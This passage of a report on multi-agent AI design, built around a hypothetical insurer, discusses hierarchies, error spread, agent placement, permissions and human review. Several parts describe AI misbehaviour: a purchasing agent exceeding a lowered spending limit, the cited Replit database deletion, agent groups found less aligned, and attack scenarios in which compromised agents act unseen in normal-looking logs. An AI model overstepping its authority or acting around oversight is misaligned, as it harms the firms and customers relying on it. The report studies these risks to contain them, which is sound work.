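These correlations are based on self-reports, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways. Neither DORA nor Dell'Acqua and colleagues counted handoffs. Still, the pattern fits the view that AI speeds up work inside a unit more readily than it makes the connections between units safe.

Whether removing a handoff reduces errors depends on what the receiving unit does. Let e be the share of cases that contain an error before the handoff, c the share of those errors that the receiving unit catches, and h the share of all cases in which the handoff adds a new error. Afterwards, the share with an error is roughly:

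e × (1 − c) + h

The handoff lowers the error rate only if it catches more errors (c × e) than it adds (h). Suppose 2% of claims contain an error and the handoff to payments introduces errors in another 0.5%. If payments checks only that the numbers on the form agree with one another, it catches almost nothing and the error rate rises to about 2.5%, so merging the two jobs would reduce errors. If payments opens the original policy and catches 80% of the existing errors, the rate falls to 0.9%, and giving both jobs to one agent would remove that check.

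A merged agent also needs the permissions of every job it takes over. If one agent reads the policy, decides the claim and sends the money, it can turn a single misreading into a loss without any other agent handling the case. This may be acceptable for claims and payments, which depend on each other so heavily that an error in one usually reaches the other anyway. Merging claims with underwriting would save few handoffs, since the two exchange little work, but it would give one agent write access to both halves of the company.

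## What separating agents costs

Separation usually costs money. Ring-fenced banks complain of holding duplicate capital, and nine models reading every policy cost nine times as much as one. Separate agents also lose information, because an agent that summarizes its work for another has to leave something out. They may also work against one another, or be unable to help when one is overloaded.

### How many findings reach the top

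Suppose the insurer has to decide a large fire claim from 400 findings, such as invoice entries and witness statements. One agent could read all 400 and write the decision, or twenty agents could read 20 each and send summaries to a top agent, which decides. The first arrangement has one level, or tier, and the second has two.

Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, calculates how many findings survive to the final answer, a number called the yield. The calculation uses three measured constants:

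- **C = 0.571** is the chance that a finding survives one summary when it has no competition.
- **δ = 0.34** measures crowding. A finding that shares an agent's attention with others, b in all, survives with probability C × b^(−δ). Each doubling of b therefore reduces its chance by about a fifth.
- **μ = 0.939** is the chance that an agent understands the brief another agent gives it. About one brief in sixteen goes wrong.

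If N findings pass through k tiers and every agent reads the same number of items, that number is b = N^(1/k). With 400 findings and two tiers, b is 20. A finding has to survive k summaries, which happens with probability (C × b^(−δ))^k. Because b^k = N, this equals C^k × N^(−δ). Multiplying by the N findings gives C^k × N^(1−δ). The agents also have to understand a brief at every tier except the top one, so:

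yield = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

The last term is the same for every arrangement. Smaller workloads reduce crowding at each tier, but each finding has to get through more tiers, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each added tier still keeps only Cμ = 0.536 of the findings, so dividing the work can never increase the yield under this formula.

### Why a second tier can still be worth it

The case for a second tier is that it protects the top agent from errors. An agent lower down stops when its part is done, and He assumes that an error in its working text disappears with it. The top agent keeps its text for the whole task. If each item it reads is wrong with probability ε, then:

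chance that the top agent is uncorrupted = (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k))

For 400 findings and an error rate of 1%, the formulas give:

| Tiers | Items the top agent reads | Findings delivered | Chance it is uncorrupted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 30 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 82% | 13 |
| 3 | about 7 | 8.5 | 93% | 8 |

The product is the average number of findings delivered if a corrupted answer counts as zero. Two tiers score highest by this measure. Adding a second tier nearly halves the findings but makes an uncorrupted answer about 45 times as likely. Adding a third nearly halves the findings again and improves that chance by only 14%.

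Larger tasks need few more tiers. With an error rate of 2%, the best number of tiers is two for 100 findings, three for 10,000 and four for a million.

### If one wrong item is not fatal

Rong He thinks the formula for corruption is too harsh because it treats a single wrong item as total failure. Treating it that way may be right for a misread contents limit, which can decide the whole payout, but a wrong date on one of 400 invoices will seldom matter.

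If a wrong item spoils the answer only one time in ten, the formula's products become about 20 for one tier, 16 for two and 8.5 for three, so a single agent does best. With 400 findings and a 1% error rate, two tiers are better only if more than about one wrong item in six would spoil the answer.

The formula is also too lenient because it gives a summary of twenty findings the same 1% chance of being wrong as a single finding, even though a summary can pass on errors from the findings it includes. With the measured constants, each first-tier summary carries about four findings, so the top agent with two tiers receives about 82 findings. If 1% of those are wrong, its chance of being uncorrupted is 44%, not the 82% the formula gives. The product falls from 13 to 7 for two tiers and from 8 to 6 for three. Two tiers are still best if any error is fatal, but mainly because the summaries leave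 out so much, including many of the errors. Adding a tier also protects much less against errors that all the agents share.

### Where the three constants come from

None of the constants comes from a hierarchy of agents at work in a firm. For C, He used records of 600 research runs in which an agent searched the web. A search returned exactly one result 550 times, and the agent mentioned that result in its next turn in 57.1% of those cases. These records show one agent noting search results rather than a subordinate writing a report. A result that the agent rightly ignored also counts as lost.

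The crowding exponent comes from 98,768 web addresses in the same runs. Among addresses that the agent had a similar number of chances to use after they arrived, the agent was less likely to use those that arrived later, when its context was fuller. In one such group, it used 8.0% of the addresses that arrived when it had 5 to 15 in view, and 1.8% of those that arrived when it had more than 250.

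The figure for briefs comes from 1,012 multi-agent runs in the MAST collection, and almost entirely from one framework where the number of handoffs varied enough to measure its effect. The formula counts a misunderstood brief as a complete loss, although the agent usually returns something useful, so it probably overstates the loss from misunderstood briefs.

The claim that division never increases the yield is also less certain than the algebra makes it seem. When a search returned about 18 results, the agent mentioned 36% of them in its next turn, while the formula predicts 21%. Rong He concludes that agents lose information mostly as their context fills up, not when an item arrives, so an agent that reads twenty findings and reports immediately might lose fewer than the formula predicts. If both tiers kept 36%, two tiers would deliver about 48 findings, compared with the single agent's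 30. That figure is probably too high, because mentioning a result once is easier than carrying it into a final answer. But whether two tiers deliver more than a single agent depends on how well agents summarize small batches, which a firm can test on its own documents.

### What the same money buys

A single agent becomes more expensive to run as its context grows, because it keeps rereading what it has already collected. In a study by He of 6,567 sessions with coding agents, the amount of text processed grew as the number of rounds to the power 1.39, so doubling the rounds multiplied the text processed by about 2.6.

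By these figures, twenty agents and a supervisor can process 400 findings for about a third of what one agent would cost, including the briefs and summaries. For the price of one agent reading 400 findings, the two tiers could read about 1,030 and deliver about 30, which is as many as the single agent would deliver. When the single agent would read more than roughly 400, two tiers deliver more for the same money.

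This helps a firm researching a market, where there is always more to read, but not the insurer, because its fire claim has 400 findings no matter how cheaply the agents read them. If a cheaper arrangement omits the decisive invoice, the insurer could lose far more money than it saves.

### Which tasks gain from several agents

The yield formula covers only one kind of loss. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured whether teams of agents completed more tasks than a single agent with a similar computing budget. They tested 260 configurations of models, tasks and team structures, 180 of them on four benchmarks and 80 on two more. Most teams had three working agents, in one of four arrangements:

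- **Independent:** the agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers without checking them.
- **Supervised:** a hub agent assigns the work and combines the results.
- **Debating:** the agents discuss the task with one another over several rounds.
- **Mixed:** a supervisor directs the agents, and they can also talk to one another.

The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with the best and worst team, averaged over models:

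| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (supervised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (debating) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (debating) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (supervised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% (mixed) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (mixed) | −70% (independent) |

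Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read regulatory news, another company filings and a third can study operations, and the supervisor needs only their conclusions. A single agent with the same budget had to search these sources in turn and explored each one less. The team may still have lost information at every summary, but it had more findings to begin with.

Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A supervised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the first two jobs needed almost no work. The messages used up computation that the agents needed for the task.

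Reviewing hundreds of documents for one large insurance claim is more like the first case. Handling a single claim is more like the second, since coverage has to be settled before payment. The insurer could gain from using several agents for the review but lose from splitting the later decision among them.

The best-supported general pattern is that teams helped less where a single agent already did well. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. That figure is only approximate, because debating teams gained a little on the office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Their full statistical model, with 20 parameters, explained 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. A simple version with only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures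 of coordination added very little. The two coding benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, too few to trust the small differences between arrangements.

GEN's *Agentic AI Swarms Degrade Decision-Making* reports a much smaller study with a more extreme result. Jeremy McEntire, an engineer, gave 28 programming tasks to a single agent, which completed all of them. A hierarchy of agents completed 64%, agents coordinating through a shared environment completed 32%, and a one-way chain of agents completed none. Because the study used so few tasks and only one set of designs, the chain's failure may reflect that particular chain more than chains in general.

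### How far teams amplified errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues also give an "error amplification" factor for each arrangement, which estimates how much extra computational work resulted from coordination failures. The factor is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for supervised teams, 5.1 for mixed teams, 7.8 for debating teams and 17.2 for independent teams. The last figure does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

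The differences in actual failure rates were small. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, independent teams on 63.0% and supervised teams on 53.7%. Once the statistical model included the other coordination measures, the amplification factor had no significant effect on success.

Still, the order of the arrangements makes sense. Nobody compared the independent agents' answers, so any mistake went straight into the result. A supervisor could catch some mistakes, and supervised teams were less likely than single agents to leave out needed context or contradict themselves. But these were ordinary workers' mistakes, and in Xie and colleagues' experiments, a false claim that began with the hub reached every agent.

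Checking also made the work less efficient. A supervised team took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent, and had about a third as many successes per unit of text processed.

### Newer models

A team that helps a weak model may be unnecessary for a strong one. Kim, Gu and colleagues repeated the web research test on three models released after those in the main study:

| Model | One agent | Best team | Independent team |
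|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 36% |

The model with the best single-agent score again gained least from a team. Supervised or debating teams again did best. But independent teams, which had done badly on this task before, beat a single agent with both Gemini models. The formula for choosing an arrangement also failed here. It predicted that mixed teams would be best for all three models, but they were best for none.

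The researchers ran this follow-up themselves on one benchmark, and the three models are now about a year old. If single agents keep improving, teams will stop helping on more tasks. A firm might then need several agents mainly for containment, and should expect lower performance as a result.

### Units that undo each other's improvements

Separate units also have trouble improving their work when their choices depend on one another. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated a firm making 30 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions form five natural groups of six, with many dependencies inside each group and a weak link between neighbouring groups. Every combination of choices has a score, and the firm tries to raise its score.

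The managers do not know the natural groups. They divide the decisions among one to thirty units. In each period, every unit tries reversing one of its decisions and keeps the change if its own part of the score improves. The units act at the same time and ignore their effects on one another.

After 100 periods, a firm with the correct five units scored 0.680 on average. A firm with a single unit scored 0.663, and one with thirty units fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Three or six units did about as well as five, so small mistakes in drawing the boundaries had little effect on performance.

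With too few units, the firm tries fewer changes at once and improves slowly. The single unit reached 0.685 after 1,000 periods, so too much integration mainly delayed improvement. With too many units, each improvement can disrupt another unit. For example, suppose claims and payments can each use an old or a new form, and both work best when the forms match. Claims has the old form and payments has the new one. If both switch at once, the forms still don't match, and this can repeat every period. A single unit that changed one form at a time would fix the mismatch in one step.

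Ethiraj and Levinthal compare this with the design of Intel's Itanium chip. Separate teams worked on parts of it without knowing exactly how the parts would fit, and the first combined plan was too large to manufacture economically. Later, when engineers sped up signals in one part, they disrupted others.

They conclude that designers who are unsure should choose too few units over too many. The exception was when firms improved only by copying whole units from one another. Too many units were then better than too few, because copying a large unit brings bad decisions along with good ones. When firms also made changes inside their units, having too many units was again the worse mistake.

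The simulation does not model errors that spread, so the insurer cannot use it to decide how much separation containment requires. It does show a danger in giving each unit's agents their own target. If claims agents adjust their work to close files faster, they may send the payments unit more cases that it has to query. If payments agents respond with stricter checks, they may slow claims down again.

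### When a second boss helps

A firm can keep its units separate and still coordinate them through the people or agents in charge. *When Two Bosses Are Better Than One* (Levinthal and Workiewicz, 2018) uses a computer model to compare nearly decomposable organizations in which a subordinate has one boss, several bosses, or no direct boss.

ERIM's *Are Two Heads Better than One*, a talk abstract from a Dutch management research institute, describes what appears to be an earlier version of this work. In that model, bosses try to integrate interdependent units while subordinates try to improve their own part. A single hierarchy integrated the units best, but its subordinates specialized less well. Having several bosses worked better when integration and specialization were both important.

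At the insurer, an agent that estimates repair costs might answer to supervisors in both claims and pricing. Claims would care about the individual house, while pricing would care about using the same categories for every house. If the agent answered to only one of them, it could neglect the other's needs.

The model concerns adaptation, so it leaves out how a second supervisor affects containment. That supervisor can also give wrong instructions, and connects two units that might otherwise exchange only a quarterly table.

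### Links that absorb overload

Complete isolation can also make some failures larger. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied this with a simple model of overload inspired by power grids. They simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each, where every node had three neighbours in its own network. Units of load landed on random nodes. A node that exceeded its capacity passed one unit to each neighbour, which could overload them in turn.

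They then gave each node a link to the other network with probability p. As p rose from almost zero to about 0.075, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of a given network fell by about 70%. Above 0.075, the chance rose again. The first few links let an overloaded network send some of its load to the other, which usually absorbed it. With more links, load came back more easily, and cascades that started in the other network crossed over more often. Each new link also increased the capacity of the nodes it joined, so the system held more load that could feed a large cascade.

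The best number of links depended on what the owner wanted to prevent. Small cascades were least common with no links. The largest cascades across both networks grew as links were added, mostly because of the extra load. When Brummitt and colleagues redirected existing links instead of adding new ones, these cascades did not grow significantly.

The best level of linking may also differ between two networks, so that no single level suits both. When the weaker network had three internal links per node and the stronger had four, the weaker was safest from large cascades at a p of about 0.05 and the stronger at about 0.3.

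The result applies to the insurer's workload but not to its errors, because load leaves a node when it moves to a neighbour and a false statement does not. After a storm, claims agents may have ten times their usual number of cases, and sending some to underwriting's agents could prevent a backlog that also stops payments. But the same link gives a wrong limit another way to spread, and underwriting's agents don't absorb errors as they do extra cases.

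### Why there is no single best amount of separation

In several of these studies, the best arrangement lies between full separation and full connection because the first step away from an extreme helps a lot and later steps help less, while the drawbacks keep growing. Adding a second tier removes most of the top agent's exposure to errors, which leaves little for a third tier to remove. A few links between networks let an overloaded network send some of its load elsewhere, but further links mostly bring load in.

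But the studies' results of two tiers, five units and 7.5% of nodes are points on different scales. He varies the number of tiers, Ethiraj and Levinthal vary the number of units, and Brummitt and colleagues vary the share of nodes with an outside link. Having several bosses is not a point on a scale at all, because it adds a second line of authority.

They also measure success differently, and a firm may want to do well on several of these measures at once. Linking claims with underwriting, for example, would help the insurer after a storm but make failures harder to contain for the rest of the year.

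The best arrangement is sometimes at an extreme. One agent beat every team at crafting, and a single tier is best in He's model if wrong items seldom matter. When the best arrangement is in the middle, its position depends on the task. At an error rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the same formulas favour one agent for the 400 findings even if any error is fatal. The insurer would need to measure how often its agents err, how much their summaries omit and what a wrong item costs before using these results to choose a number of agents.

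## Where to place agents across units

A firm has to choose where to place each agent as well as how many to use. Suppose the insurer wants an agent that reads policies and reports their limits. The agent could work inside the claims unit, work at the interface between claims and payments, serve all four units as a shared assistant, or direct them as an orchestrator. In each case, assume it makes the same mistake as before and reads a $40,000 contents limit as $400,000, when the customer has claimed $90,000.

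| Placement | Units the wrong limit can reach | What would stop it | What the insurer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside claims | Claims and payments | A second reading of the policy, or a comparison in payments | A single reader for all units |
| Between claims and payments | Claims and payments | A comparison in payments | A reason for claims to open the policy |
| Shared assistant | All four | A check that does not use the assistant | Independent readings |
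| Orchestrating agent | All four | Units that look up the limit themselves | Protection against mistakes at the top |

### Tracing the wrong limit

An agent placed in the claims unit can write only to that unit's records, so its mistake still causes the same $50,000 overpayment but doesn't affect the renewal offer or the premium. The drawback is that underwriting needs its own agent to read policies, someone has to maintain both agents, and a customer may get two different answers about one policy. That disagreement can be useful, though, because staff who see it know that one reading is wrong.

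An agent at the interface between claims and payments receives the assessed damage from claims, looks up the limit and fills in the payment form. Its mistakes reach the same two units, but if it stops working, no payments go out. Claims agents also no longer have a reason to open the policy, so a check that used to happen inside claims disappears. Placing the agent here spreads failures only a little further, because claims and payments already depend on each other. It would spread them much further if placed between claims and underwriting.

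*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had information and authority that the others could not see. It sorts the failures into 20 kinds, in groups that include inconsistent records and weak verification. The agents worked for different people or firms, sometimes with opposed interests, so the results apply only partly to a single insurer. The results are still a reason to let an interface agent read both units' records and compare them.

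A shared assistant can spread the wrong limit to all four units even without write access. Claims approves the payment based on the assistant's answer, payments asks the assistant to confirm the limit, underwriting puts $400,000 in the renewal offer, and pricing calculates a premium for that amount. The check in payments can't catch the error because it relies on the same assistant that claims used.

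Claims and underwriting would be wrong together less often if they used separate readers, even ones that ran on similar models. Suppose each reader misreads 1% of policies. If both units rely on one assistant's reading, both have the wrong limit for 1% of policies. If they use separate readers whose errors have a correlation of 0.36, as Gorbett and colleagues found within a model family, both are wrong for about 0.37% of policies (0.01² + 0.36 × 0.01 × 0.99). If the errors were independent, both would be wrong for 0.01%.

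Reid and colleagues suggest giving an agent a separate context for each task and each person it serves. This would keep a saved answer from passing between units, but the insurer's agent could still misread the policy each time. They also describe a way to protect private data that could prevent this error. Agents handle only placeholders, and ordinary software fills in the real values. The insurer's agent would write "contents limit of this policy" on the form, and the software would insert $40,000 from underwriting's record. If the agent chose the placeholder for the building limit by mistake, the software could reject it because the field is for contents.

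An orchestrating agent has the same reach as the assistant but more authority. It includes the $400,000 figure in its instructions to claims, payments and underwriting, and those units are likely to carry out the instructions without checking.

The orchestrator's wide view can also help it catch errors. If a claims agent made the mistake instead, the orchestrator might receive $400,000 from claims and $40,000 from underwriting and notice the conflict. The insurer can keep much of this advantage while limiting what the orchestrator passes down. For example, the orchestrator could decide which unit works on a claim next and send only the claim number, leaving each unit to look up the limit.

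The best default for reading policies is to put an agent in each unit that needs one and have ordinary software compare the limits before any payment. A shared assistant is safer for questions whose answers nobody uses to check anyone else's work, such as how to word a letter.

### Choices that experiments partly support

**Units should exchange little, and in a fixed format.** Barrak's tests of structured handoffs support this, although the gain was large for programming and small for logic puzzles. But a format can require too much. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), two models each reviewed 288 proposed solutions to spatial tasks. When the form also required them to copy out the total loss of the alternative they recommended, Qwen found the best solution 17 times instead of 23. Mistral found it 34 times instead of 24, but its compliance with the task's rules fell from 99% to 94%,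 and software could not read 38 of its responses. Adding a field for evidence therefore does not guarantee a better review, though the experiment does not separate the effect of a longer form from that of a harder format.

**Check the result against the original task.** If every agent checks only the step before it, a wrong limit can pass every check. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests what happens when a model revises its answers after comments from a judge, which is another language model. On the test of following instructions, the blind judge did not see the instruction and the informed judge did. The table gives the share of instructions followed or answers correct:

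| | Following instructions | Answering questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After a blind judge's comments | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After an informed judge's comments | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After the bare request "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |

Checking work without seeing the original task made it worse on all three tests. The benefit of checking with the task was much smaller than this harm. It beat simply asking for a revision by only one point on the instructions test, and it slightly lowered the mathematics score. A checker at the insurer therefore needs the policy and the customer's claim, but the insurer should still measure whether the checker's corrections help. The insurer could also let the checker block a payment but not rewrite the claim.

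**Hub agents should have the least authority to act and the most checking.** Xie and colleagues' experiments with hubs and workers established the danger, but there is less evidence for the remedy. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* also compared a reviewer that could overrule another agent freely with one that could do so only with evidence. On 96 tasks, the restriction raised Qwen's share of best solutions by 6.3 percentage points and its compliance by 7.3. For Mistral, the share of best solutions fell by 2.1 points and compliance rose by 1.0. Each of these differences amounts to between one and seven tasks. Restricting a hub is still sensible because without write access it can't directly damage the policy record, but the restriction may not improve the hub's decisions.

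### Choices inferred from incidents and arithmetic

**An agent's write access should stay within one unit.** The main evidence is the insurer's propagation cost, which rose far more when a shared agent could write in both claims and underwriting than when it could only read there. The deletion of a Replit customer's database also shows the damage that write access can do when nothing separates one area of work from another. Both pieces of evidence are indirect, because neither compares similar firms that gave their agents different write access.

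A drawback of the rule is that when claims finds a real error in underwriting's record, it has to ask underwriting to correct it. The request should include the page of the policy that supports the change, so that underwriting can check the change instead of making it on trust.

**The size of a permitted action should depend on how fast staff can notice and undo it.** Suppose the insurer can bear a loss of $500,000 and needs T days to notice wrong payments. In the worst case, every payment in that time is wrong and the insurer recovers nothing, so its agents should pay at most $500,000 / T per day without approval. That limit is $500,000 a day if the insurer notices within a day, as in the earlier quota example, and $100,000 a day if it checks only every five days.

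For actions that staff can undo, the limit depends on repair time. If each repair takes five minutes, one person can reverse 96 wrong changes to customer records in an eight-hour day. If the insurer wants one person to be able to fix a day's mistakes within a working day, its agents should make no more than 96 such changes a day without a further check. Both limits are deliberately strict because they assume that agents get everything wrong, which rarely happens. A firm could relax them once it knows its agents' error rates, but a new policy form could suddenly make those rates out of date.

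**People should review agent actions that affect other units or can't be reversed.** If the insurer handles 200 claims a day and a careful review takes six minutes, reviewing every claim takes 20 hours a day. If only 20 of those claims involve a large payment or a change to another unit's records, reviewing just those takes two hours, and reviewers have time to open the policy for each one.

Reid and colleagues propose testing reviewers by planting known errors among the cases they review. Suppose the insurer plants 20 wrong limits over a month and its reviewers catch 12. The best estimate is that they catch 60% of errors, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Even this rough estimate is better than assuming that every approved limit is right. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills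 they need.

### Who can act when a limit is wrong

A firm can make these choices alone only if it controls all the agents involved. This singular governance is the first of three tiers in the report by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's AI Safety Institute. The tier depends on the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Who governs | Who can act on a failure |
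|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organization | That organization |
| Federated | Several organizations under shared rules | Each organization for its own agents, and the shared rules and systems for what passes between them |
| Open | Nobody governs the whole | Each organization for its own agents, and voluntary standards and public infrastructure where they exist |

The wrong contents limit is harder to correct at each successive tier. Among its own twenty agents, the insurer can fix the record, stop the payment and search for copies. But if it shares a claims platform with repair firms, and one firm's agent has ordered $90,000 of replacement furniture based on the wrong limit, the insurer cannot cancel that order by itself. It has to rely on terms the parties agreed beforehand, such as a clearance period in which either side can withdraw.

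In the open tier, a policyholder's personal agent might receive a message that the limit is $400,000 and act on it at once. The insurer can't recall the message or inspect the agent. Reid and colleagues recommend treating such agents as untrusted and either narrowing what the firm's own agent can do or relying on voluntary standards for establishing trust. The insurer could, for example, restrict its customer-service agent to quoting limits from underwriting's record and prevent it from promising a payment.

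A firm may move to another tier without noticing, because the change happens as soon as a customer uses an agent to contact a system the firm built for people.

The federated tier can also exist inside a firm, because Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organization if it governs its own agents. Two such units may use the same field name to mean different things, and Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. At the insurer, claims might use "limit" for the most it can pay for one loss, while underwriting uses it for the most it can pay in a year. The unit receiving a form with a "limit" field would then misread it, even though the form passed every format check. The insurer's management can prevent this by imposing a single definition, which separate companies would have to negotiate.

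Reid and colleagues also recommend narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates work, and checking that authority at each important action. In their hypothetical example, a purchasing agent checks its spending limit only at the start of a negotiation. Its owner then lowers the limit from $20,000 to $10,000, and the agent agrees to a deal above the new limit.

The framework is most useful for identifying who can fix a problem and less useful for deciding what to fix first, because Reid and colleagues deliberately list possible controls without prescribing any. They cite experiments on particular failures but did not test whether firms that follow the framework have fewer such failures.

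### Separating what agents can see

*Artificial Organisations*, a February 2026 paper by William Waites of the University of Southampton, proposes dividing the information needed to check a piece of work instead of dividing agents by unit.

Waites built a system for writing documents that relies mainly on three agents. The Composer drafts a text from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources, so it has to judge whether the text makes sense by itself. A draft usually needs 85 points to pass, and otherwise goes back to the Composer with comments. The software gives the Critic no function for opening the sources, so no instruction can make it look at them.

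The system completed 327 of 474 projects (69%). The Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and rejected 381 (52%) because at least one claim lacked support. In 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. A completed project cost an average of $0.29.

In one project, the task was to write a literature review from search results that contained only titles, authors and short excerpts. The Composer first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. A later draft that only listed the papers passed the Corroborator but scored 28. The Composer then refused to invent a review and proposed four alternatives, and the Critic gave this version 85 points.

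Waites describes the refusal as uninstructed, but the Composer's standing instructions explicitly forbid fabrication. The refusal may therefore have resulted as much from those instructions as from the separation of information.

The overall results do not show that separation helped either, because Waites ran no comparison. A single agent that wrote and checked the documents might have done as well, and so might a Critic that was told to ignore the sources. A checker that accepted or rejected documents by coin toss would produce the same nearly even split that the paper presents as evidence of real quality control. The rise in scores is also partly a result of the procedure, since the Composer kept revising each draft to satisfy the Critic until the score was high enough.

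All the agents ran on one family of models, people supervised the work, and the system drafted the paper about itself. Waites acknowledges these limits and proposes controlled comparisons with a single agent and with agents separated only by instructions.

The most important part of the design for the insurer is that at least one checker has access to the source, which is needed to catch errors of fact such as the wrong policy limit. An agent in the Corroborator's role would open the policy and find $40,000. An agent in the Critic's role would see only the claim file, which contains no contradiction, and would probably pass it. The Critic could still help with other problems, for example by checking whether a letter to the customer explains the decision clearly.

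### Limits in official guidance

Governments have begun to recommend limits on what agents can reach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA and its partners issued in May, advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

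Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of the hypothetical insurer's work, because claims files contain personal information and payments agents send money. A firm that goes beyond the advice should at least know which of its agents violate it.

The guidance supports several of the design choices with invented scenarios, which illustrate risks but do not measure how common they are. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions. In another, an attacker uses a customer-support agent to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates them.

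In later advice, reported in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the same Australian agency recommends isolating agents, strictly controlling interactions between systems, and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

Singapore's approach is more permissive. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital regulator, IMDA, tells firms to limit the tools and systems an agent can use and to distinguish permission to read from permission to write. It asks for human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. Under this framework, the insurer could use agents for payments if it limited their authority and had people approve the largest payments.

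IMDA also points out that using several agents lets a firm set each one's tools and permissions separately. The firm loses that advantage if the agents share one login. The framework suggests a fixed sequence of agents for well-defined tasks, and agents that work in parallel and hand over to one another for open-ended ones. It does not compare how far errors spread in each arrangement.

Much of the Australian-led guidance is about attackers, while the design choices here are mainly about errors. Boundaries designed to contain mistakes may not stop an agent that tries to cross them.

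### Whether rules for human units carry over

All these proposals borrow from the way people organize work. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, justifies this in general terms by arguing that any group of agents with a goal has to solve certain universal problems of organizing, whatever its members are made of. As evidence, it sorts the failures in an existing collection of 1,642 recorded runs "almost perfectly" into these problems.

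The collection appears to be that of Cemri and colleagues. They similarly conclude, as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models alone will not remove all the failures they found, because even capable individuals can fail badly in a flawed organization. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) also look to organization science for ways to design, scale and manage groups of agents.

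The sorting exercise is weaker evidence than it sounds because categories such as dividing work or sharing information are so broad that almost any failure in a group might fit one of them. Two failures in the same category can also need different remedies. If a human claims assessor doesn't tell the payments unit about a policy limit, a manager can explain why it matters and expect the assessor to remember. An agent that omits the limit may do so again in its next session unless someone changes its instructions or the form. This is consistent with the INSEAD paper, which claims only that the problems are universal and says that workable solutions for agents "remain to be discovered".

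Reid and colleagues help to identify which rules for human organizations carry over to agents. Limited permissions, separate duties and audit trails resemble established practice in human organizations, and a firm can extend them to agents. Other rules depend on facts about people. The threat of dismissal, for example, does not deter an agent, and a manager who reviews work once a day may catch a person's mistake in time but not an agent's. The Australian-led guidance similarly warns that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

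Some rules made for employees carry over to agents only in part. Requiring two employees to approve a payment works partly because they notice different things and each has a reason not to cover for the other. Two copies of one agent may overlook the same thing, and neither is deterred by the risk of losing a job. The insurer can keep the rule, but the second approval should come from a person or from software that reads underwriting's record directly.

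Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. They compared groups of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in two practical settings, one of them an AI consultancy. The groups achieved business goals better but were less aligned, meaning that their conduct was further from what people would want. This conflicts with the hope that organization alone makes unreliable agents reliable.

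One possible explanation is that dividing a task also divides responsibility for its effects. Suppose the insurer tells one agent to reduce payouts, another to draft refusals and a third to send them. Each can do its part well while customers with valid claims receive nothing, because no agent sees both the policy and the refusal. A single agent that saw the whole case might notice the problem. Separating agents can therefore stop one agent's misreading of a limit from spreading and still produce a harmful decision, so someone has to compare the final decision with what the policy promises the customer.
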